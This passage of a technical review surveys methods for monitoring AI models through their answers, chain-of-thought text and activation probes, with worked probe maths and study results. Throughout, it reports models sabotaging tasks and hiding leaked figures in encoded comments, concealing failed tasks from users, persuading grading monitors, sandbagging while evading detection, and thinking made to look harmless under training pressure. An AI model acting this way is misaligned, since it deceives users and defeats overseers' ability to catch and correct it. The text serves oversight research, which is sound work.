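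The averages include some weak results. Monitorability was very low on the Reddit anecdotes, which test whether a monitor can tell that the model is agreeing with the user to please them. Scores on several outcome-property tests were also fairly low, mostly because of false alarms. Some of those alarms were reasonable. In two sabotage tests, the monitor often flagged a model that had tried sabotage and failed, which the original labels counted as harmless. The researchers filtered out these cases as a temporary fix.

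More text can also mislead a monitor. While watching OpenAI's own training runs, Guan and colleagues found a few cases where their monitors were fooled by text in the final response that seemed designed to persuade the model grading it. This is a reason to run separate monitors on the answer and the thinking instead of giving both to one monitor, but they leave evaluating such combinations to future work.

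They also compared models from different companies, and OpenAI's tended to score higher. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have been better at reading thinking that resembled their own. The comparison left out Gemini 2.5 and 3 and the Claude 4 models because their developers share only summaries of the models' thinking.

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish. All three now report how monitors perform with and without access to the thinking tokens. The companies use different tasks, conditions and metrics, so readers can't tell from these reports which company's models show the largest improvement in monitoring from that access.

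The advantage of reading the thinking has shrunk in at least one newer model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the same suite to Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For most lengths of thinking, monitors that read only the thinking and monitors that read everything did worse on Astra than on Sol. Monitors that read only actions and answers did better on Astra than on Sol, but still substantially worse than the other two kinds of monitor.

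Some of that improvement is real. In the diagnosis test, Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. Astra's thinking, even when it was long, tended to give what looked like independent reasons for the same diagnosis. These results suggest that other models could mention a hint only in the answer more often than the 0.5% of responses in Young's study, which would make answer screening more useful than Young's figures imply. OpenAI doesn't report how often the answer and the thinking differed within a single response, so this remains a guess.

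Other parts of the improvement are less welcome. In one sabotage test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra was easier to catch because it was worse at hiding the leak. It usually put the figures in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol hid them more subtly.

### Longer thinking and more training

Models that think for longer are generally easier to monitor, and developers can choose how much reasoning effort a model uses. Guan and colleagues trained a family of models that varied a hundredfold in the computing power used for pretraining, the initial stage of learning from large amounts of text. They found that a developer could replace a large model running at low effort with a smaller one running at higher effort, which would be a little less capable but much easier to monitor. They call this loss of capability a "monitorability tax". Its exact size is uncertain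 because they trained each size of model only once, and the medium-sized model was well off the trend.

Korbak and colleagues worried that heavier reinforcement learning might make the thinking harder to read. Guan and colleagues looked for this effect in two of OpenAI's large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability rose in the early steps of both runs and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable dip midway through the Codex run. It mostly rose and fell with the amount of thinking.

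Two runs are a small sample, and neither applied direct pressure to the style or content of the thinking. Davies and Bearman warn that training a model against a monitor of its thinking can make the thinking look harmless while the behaviour stays the same.

When Guan and colleagues let weaker monitors reason for longer about a stronger model's responses, the monitors became more accurate. Accuracy improved faster for monitors that could read the stronger model's thinking.

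Follow-up questions also improved detection, especially when the model had thought only briefly the first time. The researchers asked models questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave the monitor both the new thinking and the new answer. Giving the monitor only the new answer helped less, and OpenAI concludes that models are less forthcoming in their replies than in their thinking. That fits Mehta's finding that models rarely admitted a hint's influence when asked. Mehta studied mostly visible replies, and might have learned more from the thinking behind the denials.

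### When the evidence has to be written down

A monitor can rely on the thinking tokens only for *necessary reasoning*, which is too long for the model to do within its activations. The model might not write out *unnecessary reasoning*, which is short enough to do there.

A model can copy the professor's D in the planet question without writing out any reasoning. Suppose the hint instead tells the model to multiply 43 by 87, add up the digits of the product, divide the sum by four and convert the remainder to a letter, with A as zero. The product is 3,741, its digits add up to 15, and the remainder is 3, which gives D. A model that can't do all this in its activations has to write down some of the working, which a monitor would easily notice because it has nothing to do with planets.

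In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, responded to hint tests such as Anthropic's by testing whether an automated monitor could detect when a model had used a clue. METR gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. When a model needed its chain of thought to use the clue, the chain of thought almost always contained enough information for the monitor to detect its use, according to METR's *June-August 2025 progress report* (2025).

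METR argued that reasoning can be highly informative even when it is not strictly faithful, since a monitor only needs to find out that the model used the clue. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* had made a related point about Anthropic's paper, arguing that planning to deceive developers, unlike following an easy hint, would probably require a model to reason at length in its chain of thought.

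This is a good answer to the claim, based on hint tests, that chains of thought are useless, but it doesn't cover simple misbehaviour. In one environment in OpenAI's suite, the model can't complete its task because an image is missing or every tool call fails, and the misbehaviour is to hide this from the user. Among the outcome-property tests, Guan and colleagues found real misses only in this environment. The misses they examined in the others seemed to come from wrong labels. Claiming to have finished a task takes no planning, so the thinking doesn't have to contain any trace of the decision.

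A difficult task can also include a bad decision that is easy to make without written reasoning. An agent may need to write pages of reasoning about a program but choose to skip a safety check in a single unwritten step. Newer models can also solve harder tasks without writing out the steps, so fewer tasks require written reasoning.

### Right answers with faulty reasoning

A final answer can look fine even when the process behind it is flawed. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had three leading models each answer 79 difficult physics questions in numbered steps. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were correct throughout, 83 reached a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite containing an error.

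One question was whether adding a mute to a violin's bridge makes the resonance frequency go up or down. A model answered "down" on the grounds that the *amplitude* decreases. The answer was right because the frequency also goes down, but the argument was about the wrong quantity.

Eight language models then looked for errors, with and without the reference answer. The table compares their average performance with a check that flags a solution only if its final answer is wrong. The monitors' percentages are approximate, and some are calculated from the published averages.

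| Method | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers with an error flagged | Sound solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the final answer with the reference | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Monitors without the reference answer | 65% | 52% | 35% |
| Monitors with the reference answer | 95% | 44% | 24% |

The simple check catches none of the 24 solutions in the middle column, but its g-mean² over the whole set is 0.78, higher than the 0.70 scored by Claude Fable 5, the best monitor without the reference answer. A monitor can therefore score well overall while missing every case that requires reading the argument.

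The monitors weren't much better at judging the argument. Without the reference answer, they flagged about half of the 24 flawed solutions but also a third of the sound ones. The reference answer helped a lot when the solution's final answer was wrong, but there was no evidence that it helped when the final answer was right.

Yeadon and colleagues took solutions with wrong answers and told the monitors that those answers were correct. The share of solutions flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when the monitors had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no reference answer. In 177 cases, a monitor without a reference answer had identified the exact step where the reasoning first went wrong. When told that the wrong answer was correct, it passed the solution in 98 of those cases.

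This could easily happen by accident. Of the 99 questions that the researchers reviewed closely, 16 came with a faulty reference answer.

The 24 solutions are weaker evidence about dangerous behaviour. The argument for the answer failed in only two of them. The other errors were in side remarks, didn't affect the result, came up while exploring an approach, or were later repaired. All the errors were honest mistakes, and the solutions were written for a reader, so the experiment tested monitors on visible working and not on private thinking tokens. But the problem has the same structure when a model cheats on a coding test. The output can pass every check, so a monitor that looks only at the result has nothing to flag.

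### Where answer screening still works

A monitor doesn't need a model's reasoning to flag an output that is itself harmful, such as a reply containing someone's medical records or an agent's deletion of a customer's files. OpenAI reports that for many types of severe misbehaviour, highly destructive actions would be incriminating enough for a monitor that can't see the model's thinking.

In another test, OpenAI told Astra to carry out a sabotage task alongside ordinary coding work and to keep it hidden. Monitors that could read the actions were significantly better at detecting the sabotage than monitors that read only the thinking. A monitor with access to everything, tuned to catch as much as possible, detected almost all of the sabotage. Thinking tokens are therefore more useful on average but not on every task, and their advantage may be least reliable when a model is trying not to be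 caught.

When a company hides a model's thinking, outsiders can screen only its answers. Screening answers also takes less compute than reading the thinking. A monitor that read only the answers in Young's study would have had very little text to process. The saving is smaller for agents, whose tool calls can be long.

Young also suggests flagging any response whose answer and thinking differ in content. This would be impractical with one-letter answers, since almost every response would be flagged. It might work better where users ask for explanations, but Young didn't test it.

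Answers and actions are least useful to a monitor when harmful behaviour looks like an ordinary failure. OpenAI gives the example of a model that deliberately underperforms in safety research or on an important test. Its actions show poor work, which could also come from a lack of ability. The model's thinking might show whether the underperformance was deliberate, but when OpenAI prompted Astra to underperform on purpose, it could evade even monitors built to detect this behaviour.

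## How an activation probe is built and read

The third tier uses activations to look for bad responses that neither the answer nor the thinking tokens reveal. An activation probe converts activations into a score for one property. To build a probe, developers choose the property, collect labelled examples, record activations and fit a classifier. They then combine its scores across many tokens and decide which scores raise an alarm.

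### From labelled examples to a score

The examples used to build a probe determine what it measures. If developers want to detect sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false claim, but all the positive examples contain agreement and all the negative ones contain disagreement, the probe can succeed by detecting agreement of any kind. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tried to prevent this. In their examples, a professor states a belief, such as that Bishkek is in Germany, and the assistant replies. In 29% of the negative examples, the assistant agrees with a *true* claim, so a probe that detects only agreement gets those wrong. They didn't check how their probes scored the two kinds of agreement, so the probes may still rely partly on agreement alone.

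In the deception examples, one system prompt told the assistant to be honest and another told it to be deceptive, but both replies began with the same words, "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". Bajwa and Poesio recorded activations only at those words, because if they had included the system prompt, the probe could have succeeded by detecting the word "deceptive".

A probe for Young's silent cases would need labels from pairs of runs, one with the hint and one without. In the planet question, the run with the professor's hint is a positive example if the model answers D in that run but B without the hint, and a negative example if it answers D both times, even though the final answer is the same.

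The developers then run the examples through the model and save the activations from one layer. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, and the activations at each layer consist of 8,192 numbers per token. To choose a layer, developers usually fit a probe at each of several layers on part of the training data and compare the probes on the rest. In a smaller Llama model with 32 layers, Bajwa and Poesio chose layer 12 for deception and layer 19 for sycophancy.

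The simplest common classifier is a logistic linear probe. It multiplies each activation number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and squeezes the total into a value between 0 and 1:

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot a+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ the constant. Take an activation with only three numbers, $a=(2.0,\,-1.0,\,0.5)$, and suppose that training produced $w=(0.8,\,-0.4,\,1.2)$ and $b=-1.0$. Then

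$$w\cdot a+b=1.6+0.4+0.6-1.0=1.6,\qquad p=\sigma(1.6)\approx 0.83.$$

A second activation, $(0.5,\,1.0,\,0.5)$, gives a total of −0.4 and a score of about 0.40.

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to move the probe's output towards 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones, while the language model stays unchanged. With 8,192 weights and a few hundred examples, a probe can separate the training set perfectly by fitting chance patterns, so developers penalize large weights and test the probe on held-out examples.

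An even simpler method skips the fitting and subtracts the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive examples, using the difference as $w$. This is often a slightly worse detector because it ignores how widely the activations vary within each group.

### From one token to a whole response

The formula scores one token, but Young's median thinking text was more than 4,000 tokens long, so developers need a way to combine, or *pool*, the token scores. Here are the results of four pooling methods on two invented five-token passages. The scores are totals before the squeeze, so any score above zero counts towards the property.

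| Method | One strong token: −2, −2, 4, −2, −2 | Weak evidence throughout: 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | −2 | 1 |
| Mean | −0.8 | 1 |
| Maximum | 4 | 1 |
| Learned attention | 3.0 | 1 |

*Attention pooling* learns two lists of weights. One list, $v$, scores each token for the property, as before. The other, $q$, determines how much that token counts:

$$s=\sum_{i}\frac{e^{q\cdot a_i}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot a_j}}\,(v\cdot a_i).$$

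In the first passage, I assume that $q\cdot a$ is 3 for the strong token and 0 for the others, which gives the strong token 83% of the weight. In the second, all tokens have equal weight.

The differences grow with length. If one token scores 4 and 3,999 others score −2, the mean is −1.9985, almost the same as for a text with no strong token. The maximum would still be 4, but taking the maximum also makes false alarms more likely as the text gets longer. If each harmless token has a 1-in-10,000 chance of setting off the alarm, independently of the others, a harmless 50-token answer causes a false alarm 0.5% of the time, and a harmless 4,000-token trace does so 33% of the time.

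No pooling method is best on every task. On conversations unlike the training data, Bajwa and Poesio's best detector of high stakes averaged over all tokens and reached an AUROC of 0.774, while the last-token probes reached only 0.69. For sycophancy, a last-token probe was best, at 0.879, because the replies followed a template and differed mainly at the end. Attention pooling needs data to learn which tokens matter. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), it did consistently worse than averaging, possibly because positive examples were too rare for it to learn this.

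Single-token probes struggle most with long reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of four options DeepSeek-R1 would eventually choose, and tested them at every point in its thinking. A linear probe that used only the current token was right 31.9% of the time, against roughly 28% for guessing. An attention probe that used all the tokens up to that point was right 88.0% of the time. They trained the attention probe on reasoning cut off at random places, so it couldn't rely on a complete trace.

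This is probably because the network doesn't need to store its answer at every token. When it generates "the" in the middle of a sentence about Neptune's winds, the activations at that position mostly have to support predicting the next word. Information about the answer can remain at a few earlier positions, where both later layers and an attention probe can retrieve it.

The comparison didn't include an averaging probe, so it is better evidence for using many tokens than for learned attention. It also doesn't rule out single-token probes at well-chosen positions. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) used one token just before the thinking began or one at its end, where information about the answer is more likely to be present.

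### Setting the alarm

A probe score of 0.83 doesn't mean that the property is present in 83% of such cases, because developers often train on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, while real problems may be rare. Pooling can shift the scores further. Developers therefore set the threshold using harmless traffic from the setting where they plan to use the probe.

Suppose the probe's developers score 10,000 harmless conversations. For a false-positive rate of 1%, they set the threshold just below the 100th-highest score. If that score is 0.87, the toy response, which scored 0.83, does not trigger an alarm. They then apply the same threshold to known bad cases to measure recall.

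At a million conversations a day, a 1% false-positive rate means about 10,000 false alarms daily. That is far too many if each one blocks a user, but it may be acceptable if each one only triggers a second automatic check.

### Recursive Feature Machines

In a linear probe, raising a given activation number always moves the score in the same direction. So no choice of weights can capture a property that is present when two numbers are both high or both low, and absent when they differ.

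The Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), which *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) introduced, can. It scores a new activation by comparing it with every labelled training example, and the closest examples have the most influence. A formula called a kernel defines the closeness of two activations $x$ and $z$:

$$K(x,z)=e^{-d/L},\qquad d^2=(x-z)^{\top}M\,(x-z).$$

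Here $d$ is the distance between the two activations, and the number $L$ sets how quickly similarity falls as $d$ grows. The matrix $M$ sets how much each direction in the activations contributes to $d$, and at first all directions contribute equally.

Training alternates between two steps. The first gives each training example a weight, so that the weighted similarities reproduce the labels as well as possible. The second measures how steeply the resulting score changes when the activations change, and rebuilds $M$ from the average:

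$$M_{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}.$$

Directions that strongly affect the score now count for more, and irrelevant ones count for less. Suppose two activations differ by 3 in one number and by 4 in another. Their distance starts at 5, which gives a similarity of 0.61 with $L=10$. If the second number turns out not to matter and the first keeps its weight, the distance falls to 3 and the similarity rises to 0.74. Mirtaheri and Belkin repeat the two steps ten times.

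The RFM's extra flexibility doesn't always help. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on the best single layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama model. On harmful requests to agents, the RFM had an F1 score of 0.81 and a logistic probe had 0.56. On toxic chat messages, the RFM had 0.57 and the logistic probe had 0.61. The paper's best results usually came from combining several layers and using an RFM somewhere in the system. In Mirtaheri and Belkin's tests, the RFM generally beat a linear probe at detecting hint-driven answers, most clearly before any thinking, but the linear probe was better for Llama at the end of the thinking. An RFM also has to keep its training examples and compare each new activation with all of them, whereas a linear probe needs only one list of weights.

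### A complete example: detecting high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built a probe from start to finish and compared it with language-model monitors. They trained it to detect whether a conversation is *high-stakes*, meaning that the model's output could have serious consequences, as medical or investment advice might.

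The researchers had GPT-4o invent pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and write a message that someone in each might send. In one pair, a coastal community asks how to gather evidence of illegal waste dumping, and a teacher asks how to revive interest in a school composting project. The roughly 8,000 training messages varied in tone and length and were written in four languages. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped those with ratings in the middle of the scale.

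The probe could still have been relying on vocabulary alone. A classifier that only counted words could label 88.9% of the training data correctly, because words such as "crisis" indicated high stakes and words such as "whiskers" indicated low stakes. The researchers removed messages containing the most misleading words. On the test data, a similar word-based classifier did much worse than the probe, so the probe must use more than vocabulary.

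The test data came from six outside collections, including medical notes, conversations between doctors and patients, agents' tool use and social media posts about mental health. GPT-4o also labelled this data. Human reviewers agreed with its high-or-low labels 87% of the time, and with each other 78% of the time.

The main probe used attention pooling at layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B. The language-model monitors in this table received only an instruction to classify the conversation:

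| Monitor | Mean AUROC on the six test sets | Arithmetic operations per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 0.916 | 16 million |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.877 or 0.916 | 16 trillion |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.929 or 0.970 | 140 trillion |

McKenzie and colleagues give a different value for each language model in two parts of the paper. Depending on which values are right, the largest monitor beats the probe by a little or by quite a lot. McKenzie and colleagues also fine-tuned some smaller models on the probe's training data. The probe outperformed the ones with 1 billion and 12 billion weights, but an 8-billion-weight Llama did better than the probe. Poorly chosen training settings may have worsened the 12-billion-weight model's results.

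The probe needs about a millionth of the computation used by the 8-billion-weight monitor. This assumes the company already runs Llama-3.3-70B to answer the user, so getting the activations takes no extra computation. Anyone who had to run the conversation through the model again to get them would lose the saving.

With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. These figures are rough at such a strict setting. One test set contained only 43 low-stakes conversations, so a single false alarm there gives a rate of 2.3%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probe shouldn't be the only monitor where alarms affect users, and suggest using it as a first filter at a false-positive rate of 20–40%.

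Adding 32 labelled conversations from the intended setting to the synthetic training data noticeably improved the probe, and with more of them, it overtook the largest prompted monitor. The researchers didn't train the fine-tuned language models on these examples, so those models might have improved too.

The probe's mistakes are easy to trace to particular words. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit, but no longer did so when the researchers deleted "emergency". In another message, it gave the word "jammer" a high score for stakes, but attention pooling gave more weight to "research" and "purposes", so the probe classified the message as low-stakes.

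#### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

McKenzie and colleagues also built a *cascade*, in which the probe scores every conversation and a language model examines only some of them. They ranked the conversations by probe score, sent those closest to the middle of the ranking to the language model, and averaged its scores with the probe's. The other conversations kept their probe scores. They selected conversations around the middle of the ranking, rather than around a score of 0.5, because the probe tended to underestimate the stakes.

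With the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama as the second monitor, sending it 40% of conversations gave the same AUROC as sending it all of them. Most combinations beat the probe alone, including some whose second monitor was weaker than the probe, which suggests that the probe and the second monitor made different mistakes. The cascade didn't beat the largest prompted monitor at its best, but it came close with much less computation.

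This way of choosing cases works because half of the test conversations were high-stakes, which puts the uncertain ones near the middle of the ranking. In real traffic, they would be somewhere else. If 100 of 10,000 conversations are high-stakes, the middle 40% of the ranking covers places 3,001 to 7,000, and a decent probe will have ranked nearly all of the 100 above that, so the language model would mostly review harmless conversations. McKenzie and colleagues don't recommend this selection rule for deployment, and it would be more sensible for a real system to send the highest-scoring conversations to the language model.

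The study strongly supports using probes as a filter that takes little compute, but it has little bearing on Young's argument for a third tier, because the stakes of a conversation are usually apparent from its text and the best text monitor was more accurate than the probe. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether some dangerous states can be detected only from activations.

### What a probe's score leaves open

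A probe detects only the property its developers chose. The high-stakes probe is not built to flag a model that copies a professor's wrong answer about planets, and it is not a substitute for a deception probe. McKenzie and colleagues compared stakes labels with deception in five datasets and found a positive correlation in two, no clear correlation in two, and a negative correlation in one.

Training a probe for each property also requires labelled examples, and the most worrying behaviours are the hardest to label. Developers can stage deception by instructing a model to deceive, as Bajwa and Poesio did, but unprompted deception may produce different activations. A good score on held-back training data can't show how well a probe works on unfamiliar cases.

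A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use, such as a professor's suggestion that the model ignored. Even a probe that predicts behaviour well may rely on activations that don't help produce that behaviour.

Suppose, for example, that an activation has only two numbers. The first is 1 higher for true statements than for false ones, but also contains random noise. The second contains only the same noise. The best detector subtracts the second from the first, which cancels the noise and leaves 0 or 1. It therefore gives a large weight to the second number, even though that number carries no information about truth by itself.

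Researchers can test whether a direction matters by adding it to the activations and observing what the model does, a method called *steering*. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared a range of directions in three open models, keeping the side effects on unrelated text equal. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment was not the one that best steered it. Steering worked better with directions closer to the simple difference between average activations.

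Bajwa and Poesio also found a gap between judgement and behaviour. When they steered their model towards "high-stakes" on unfamiliar low-stakes conversations, its yes-or-no judgement of the stakes moved by up to 1.34 times the usual difference between low- and high-stakes conversations. Its replies barely changed, with ratings from another language model rising from 1.67 to at most 2.38 on a ten-point scale. That model rated only 24 replies per setting, so a small effect could have been missed.

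A flexible probe could also compute the answer itself from information about the question. Boppana and colleagues tried to rule this out by training an attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28.2%, close to chance. But even a powerful probe can't learn to answer new questions correctly from random labels. Their results by layer are better evidence. The same kind of probe did poorly on DeepSeek-R1's early layers and well from about layer 20, which suggests the model had done most of the computation by then.

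A monitor can use a signal that plays no part in causing the behaviour, as long as the two keep occurring together. But showing that a hint *caused* an answer requires either comparing the hinted run with an unhinted one or changing the activations in a way that changes the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin base their labels on comparisons with unhinted runs, but leave open whether the features their probes rely on play any causal part in the model's reasoning.

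## Experiments on influence that the text does not mention

Young ran no probes, so that study can't show whether activations would have revealed the hint's influence in the 11.8% of influenced responses with no hint words in either the thinking tokens or the answer. In March 2026, Mirtaheri and Belkin published the closest existing test. They took responses whose written reasoning didn't mention the hint and trained probes to identify which ones the hint had changed.

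The experiments used three small open models: Qwen-3-8B, which is a reasoning model, and Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, which are ordinary chat models told to think step by step. The questions came from four multiple-choice sets: MMLU, AQuA (algebra word problems), ARC-Challenge (science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). Each hint was an expert's opinion, a metadata tag that marked one option as correct, or an answer planted in the conversation as if the model had already given it.

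### Motivated, resistant and aligned responses

Young always hinted at a wrong option. Mirtaheri and Belkin hinted at every option in turn, including the correct one and the one the model had chosen without a hint. They sorted the responses into three categories. For a model that answers B to the planet question when there is no hint, these are:

| Hint | Answer with the hint | Category |
|---|---|---|
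| D | D | Motivated: the model switched to the hinted option |
| D | B | Resistant: the model kept its own answer |
| B | B | Aligned: the hint agreed with the model's own answer |

(A fourth outcome, where the model switches to an option that nobody suggested, was uncommon.)

Resistant responses are easy to recognise because the answer differs from the hint. Motivated and aligned responses both end with the hinted letter, and their text can look the same if the reasoning doesn't mention the hint. A monitor that can't separate them must either miss motivated responses or falsely flag aligned ones, where the model would have given that answer without the hint.

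The researchers dropped any response whose reasoning contained "hint", "expert" or "metadata", to keep only those that did not mention the influence. They checked a sample with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, and found that the word search had caught nearly all the mentions. They didn't filter the responses to planted answers, though, and some of those may openly mention the planted answer. Planted answers also produced the highest share of motivated responses, so part of the evidence may concern influence that the text did mention.

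### Detection before and after the thinking

The first probes used the activations from just before the model wrote its first word of reasoning to predict which runs would turn out to be motivated. Their AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82, depending on the model, the question set and the type of hint. That is well above chance, but much too weak for an alarm that blocks answers. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that a company could still use the probes to decide which requests need a closer look before it pays for thousands of thinking tokens.

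They compared their probes with GPT-5-nano as a text monitor, which read the hinted prompt, the whole chain of thought and the answer. They told GPT-5-nano how the hint worked and which option it favoured, then asked for a score between 0 and 1 for whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. They left resistant responses out of this comparison, so the monitors only had to separate motivated responses from aligned ones.

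Probes run before any thinking did about as well as GPT-5-nano after it had read everything. Probes run at the end of the thinking clearly beat GPT-5-nano for Qwen and Gemma, and beat it by a smaller margin for Llama. On one science question, Qwen chose A without a hint and B when a metadata tag pointed to B. Its reasoning supported B without mentioning the tag. GPT-5-nano did not flag the response, while the probe gave it a score of 0.954.

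### Presence, conflict or reliance

A probe that detected only the hint's presence would score 0.5 in this experiment, because the prompts in all three categories contain a hint.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained separate probes to identify which option the hint had favoured. At the end of the thinking, these probes were right more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma, where guessing gives 20% or 25%. Their accuracy stayed high when the model had not followed the hint, which shows that an unused hint can leave a strong trace. A similar problem affects lie detection. In a control experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes could still identify which instruction a model had received when its replies made no claim that could be a lie.

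Ruling out presence doesn't establish reliance, however. A probe could instead detect *conflict*, meaning that the hint points away from the option the model would otherwise choose. Conflict occurs in both motivated and resistant runs. With four options, one hint in four agrees with the model's own choice, so suppose that 100 runs consist of 25 aligned, 45 resistant and 30 motivated ones. A perfect detector of conflict would rank every motivated run above the aligned ones and tie it with the resistant ones, for an AUROC of

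$$\frac{25+0.5\times 45}{70}\approx 0.68.$$

With 50 motivated and 25 resistant runs, a conflict detector would reach 0.75. Both values fall inside the published range for the probes that ran before thinking. When the task is only to separate motivated from aligned responses, the detector would score 1. Comparing motivated runs with resistant runs alone would show whether a probe detects anything beyond conflict, but Mirtaheri and Belkin don't report that comparison.

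A probe could also use the correctness of the hint as a shortcut. If a model answers 70% of four-option questions correctly without help, 70% of the hints that agree with its answer are right, compared with 10% of the hints that disagree. A probe that detected only whether the hint was wrong could then separate motivated from aligned responses with an AUROC of about 0.80, assuming that the model follows right and wrong hints equally often. Correctness has also been a problem in related work. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) found that knowing whether an answer was wrong predicted human judgements of unfaithful reasoning with an AUROC of 0.696.

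Neither shortcut would make the probes worthless. If a monitor has access to the hint, and a probe indicates that the model would otherwise have chosen a different option, an answer that matches the hint is good evidence of influence. But such a monitor can also test for influence directly, by deleting the hint and generating a second response. Probes would be more useful for cues that nobody has identified, but this experiment included none.

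The labels miss influence that leaves the answer unchanged. Suppose the professor suggests B, and the model copies it without any thought but would also have reached B unaided. The response counts as aligned even though the model relied entirely on the professor. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that comparing runs with and without a cue can't establish whether the cue influenced any individual response. Such comparisons show how often a cue changes the outcome, so they draw conclusions only about whole sets of responses. Mirtaheri and Belkin turned off random sampling, which makes each comparison repeatable, but their label still records only whether the answer changed, not whether the model used the hint.

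Mirtaheri and Belkin didn't change the activations to test whether their models use the information the probes detect. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) ran such a test in *Decodability is Not Causality*, on a probe for truthfulness in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

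### The U-shaped curve

For Qwen on MMLU questions with an expert's hint, the probes at layer 20 recovered the hinted option with an accuracy of 0.99 at the start of the thinking. Accuracy fell close to the chance level of 0.25 in the middle and rose to 0.95 near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer, even though the text never mentions it.

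The information may still be in the network during the dip in the middle, because each probe read only one token. Single-token probes also did little better than guessing in Boppana and colleagues' tests. The hint stays in the prompt throughout, and the model can retrieve it from there at later tokens.

The rise at the end also has a simpler explanation. Just before a model writes "B", its activations have to contain whatever produces "B", and in motivated and aligned responses that is also the hinted option. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) measured this effect on synthetic logic puzzles with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. A probe recovered the final answer 18% of the time (chance level) sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, and 86% of the time one token before. When the model was about to name a wrong candidate, a probe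 recovered that candidate 97% of the time, while a probe for the final answer stayed near chance.

This explanation covers only part of the curve. The hinted option was still easy to recover when the model later gave a different answer, so the probes were not just detecting the next letter. Han and colleagues also found the reverse pattern on MMLU questions in Qwen3-8B, the reasoning model that Mirtaheri and Belkin used. A probe with access to all the thinking so far recovered the final answer much more accurately than the option the model would mention next, and it could do so before the model had mentioned any option by letter. The two experiments used different models, tasks and probes, so comparing them doesn't explain why the pattern reversed. The curve comes from one model, one question set and one type of hint.

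### A trained probe against an untrained reader

The comparison with GPT-5-nano gave the probes an advantage. For MMLU, Mirtaheri and Belkin had 3,200 training questions with four hinted versions of each, and trained a new probe for every combination of model, question set and hint type. Each probe could therefore learn from thousands of labelled responses how a particular model behaves when a particular kind of hint changes its answer. GPT-5-nano got a page of instructions and no examples. It was also a small model, and much stronger models are now available.

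The result supports the practical claim that a company with labelled examples and access to activations can build a better monitor than a cheap prompted model that reads the text. It doesn't show that the text lacked the information. Motivated responses might share patterns of wording that a text monitor could learn, such as brief treatment of the rival options. Testing this would require training a text monitor on the same labels.

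McKenzie and colleagues had built such monitors for high-stakes conversations. They replaced a language model's next-token prediction layer with one that outputs a score, then trained the model on labelled text. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov applied the same design to hints in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (August 2026), and also included models that write no reasoning.

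### Models that reason in continuous states

A model that reasons in *continuous states* writes no tokens while it thinks. It feeds its last list of activations back in as the next input, sometimes slightly transformed, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps before it writes its answer. The models in this study took six steps. This saves a lot of computation because a few lists of numbers replace a long chain of text, but it also means there are no thinking tokens for a second-tier monitor to read.

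Ferreira and colleagues compared four versions of a Llama model with about one billion weights. One answered immediately, one wrote out its reasoning, and two reasoned in continuous states, using the related methods CODI and SIM-CoT. Both methods teach the model to imitate a version of itself that reasons in words, and SIM-CoT adds a decoder meant to turn each state back into a written step.

The tasks were arithmetic word problems and commonsense questions. In the hinted version, the user added a guess at the answer and asked for the model's opinion. The guess was always correct, which made the test harder for the monitor, because a matching answer could also come from a model that solved the problem itself. A model would rarely give a particular wrong answer on its own, so if the hints were wrong, a monitor that knew the hint would only have to check whether the answer matched it.

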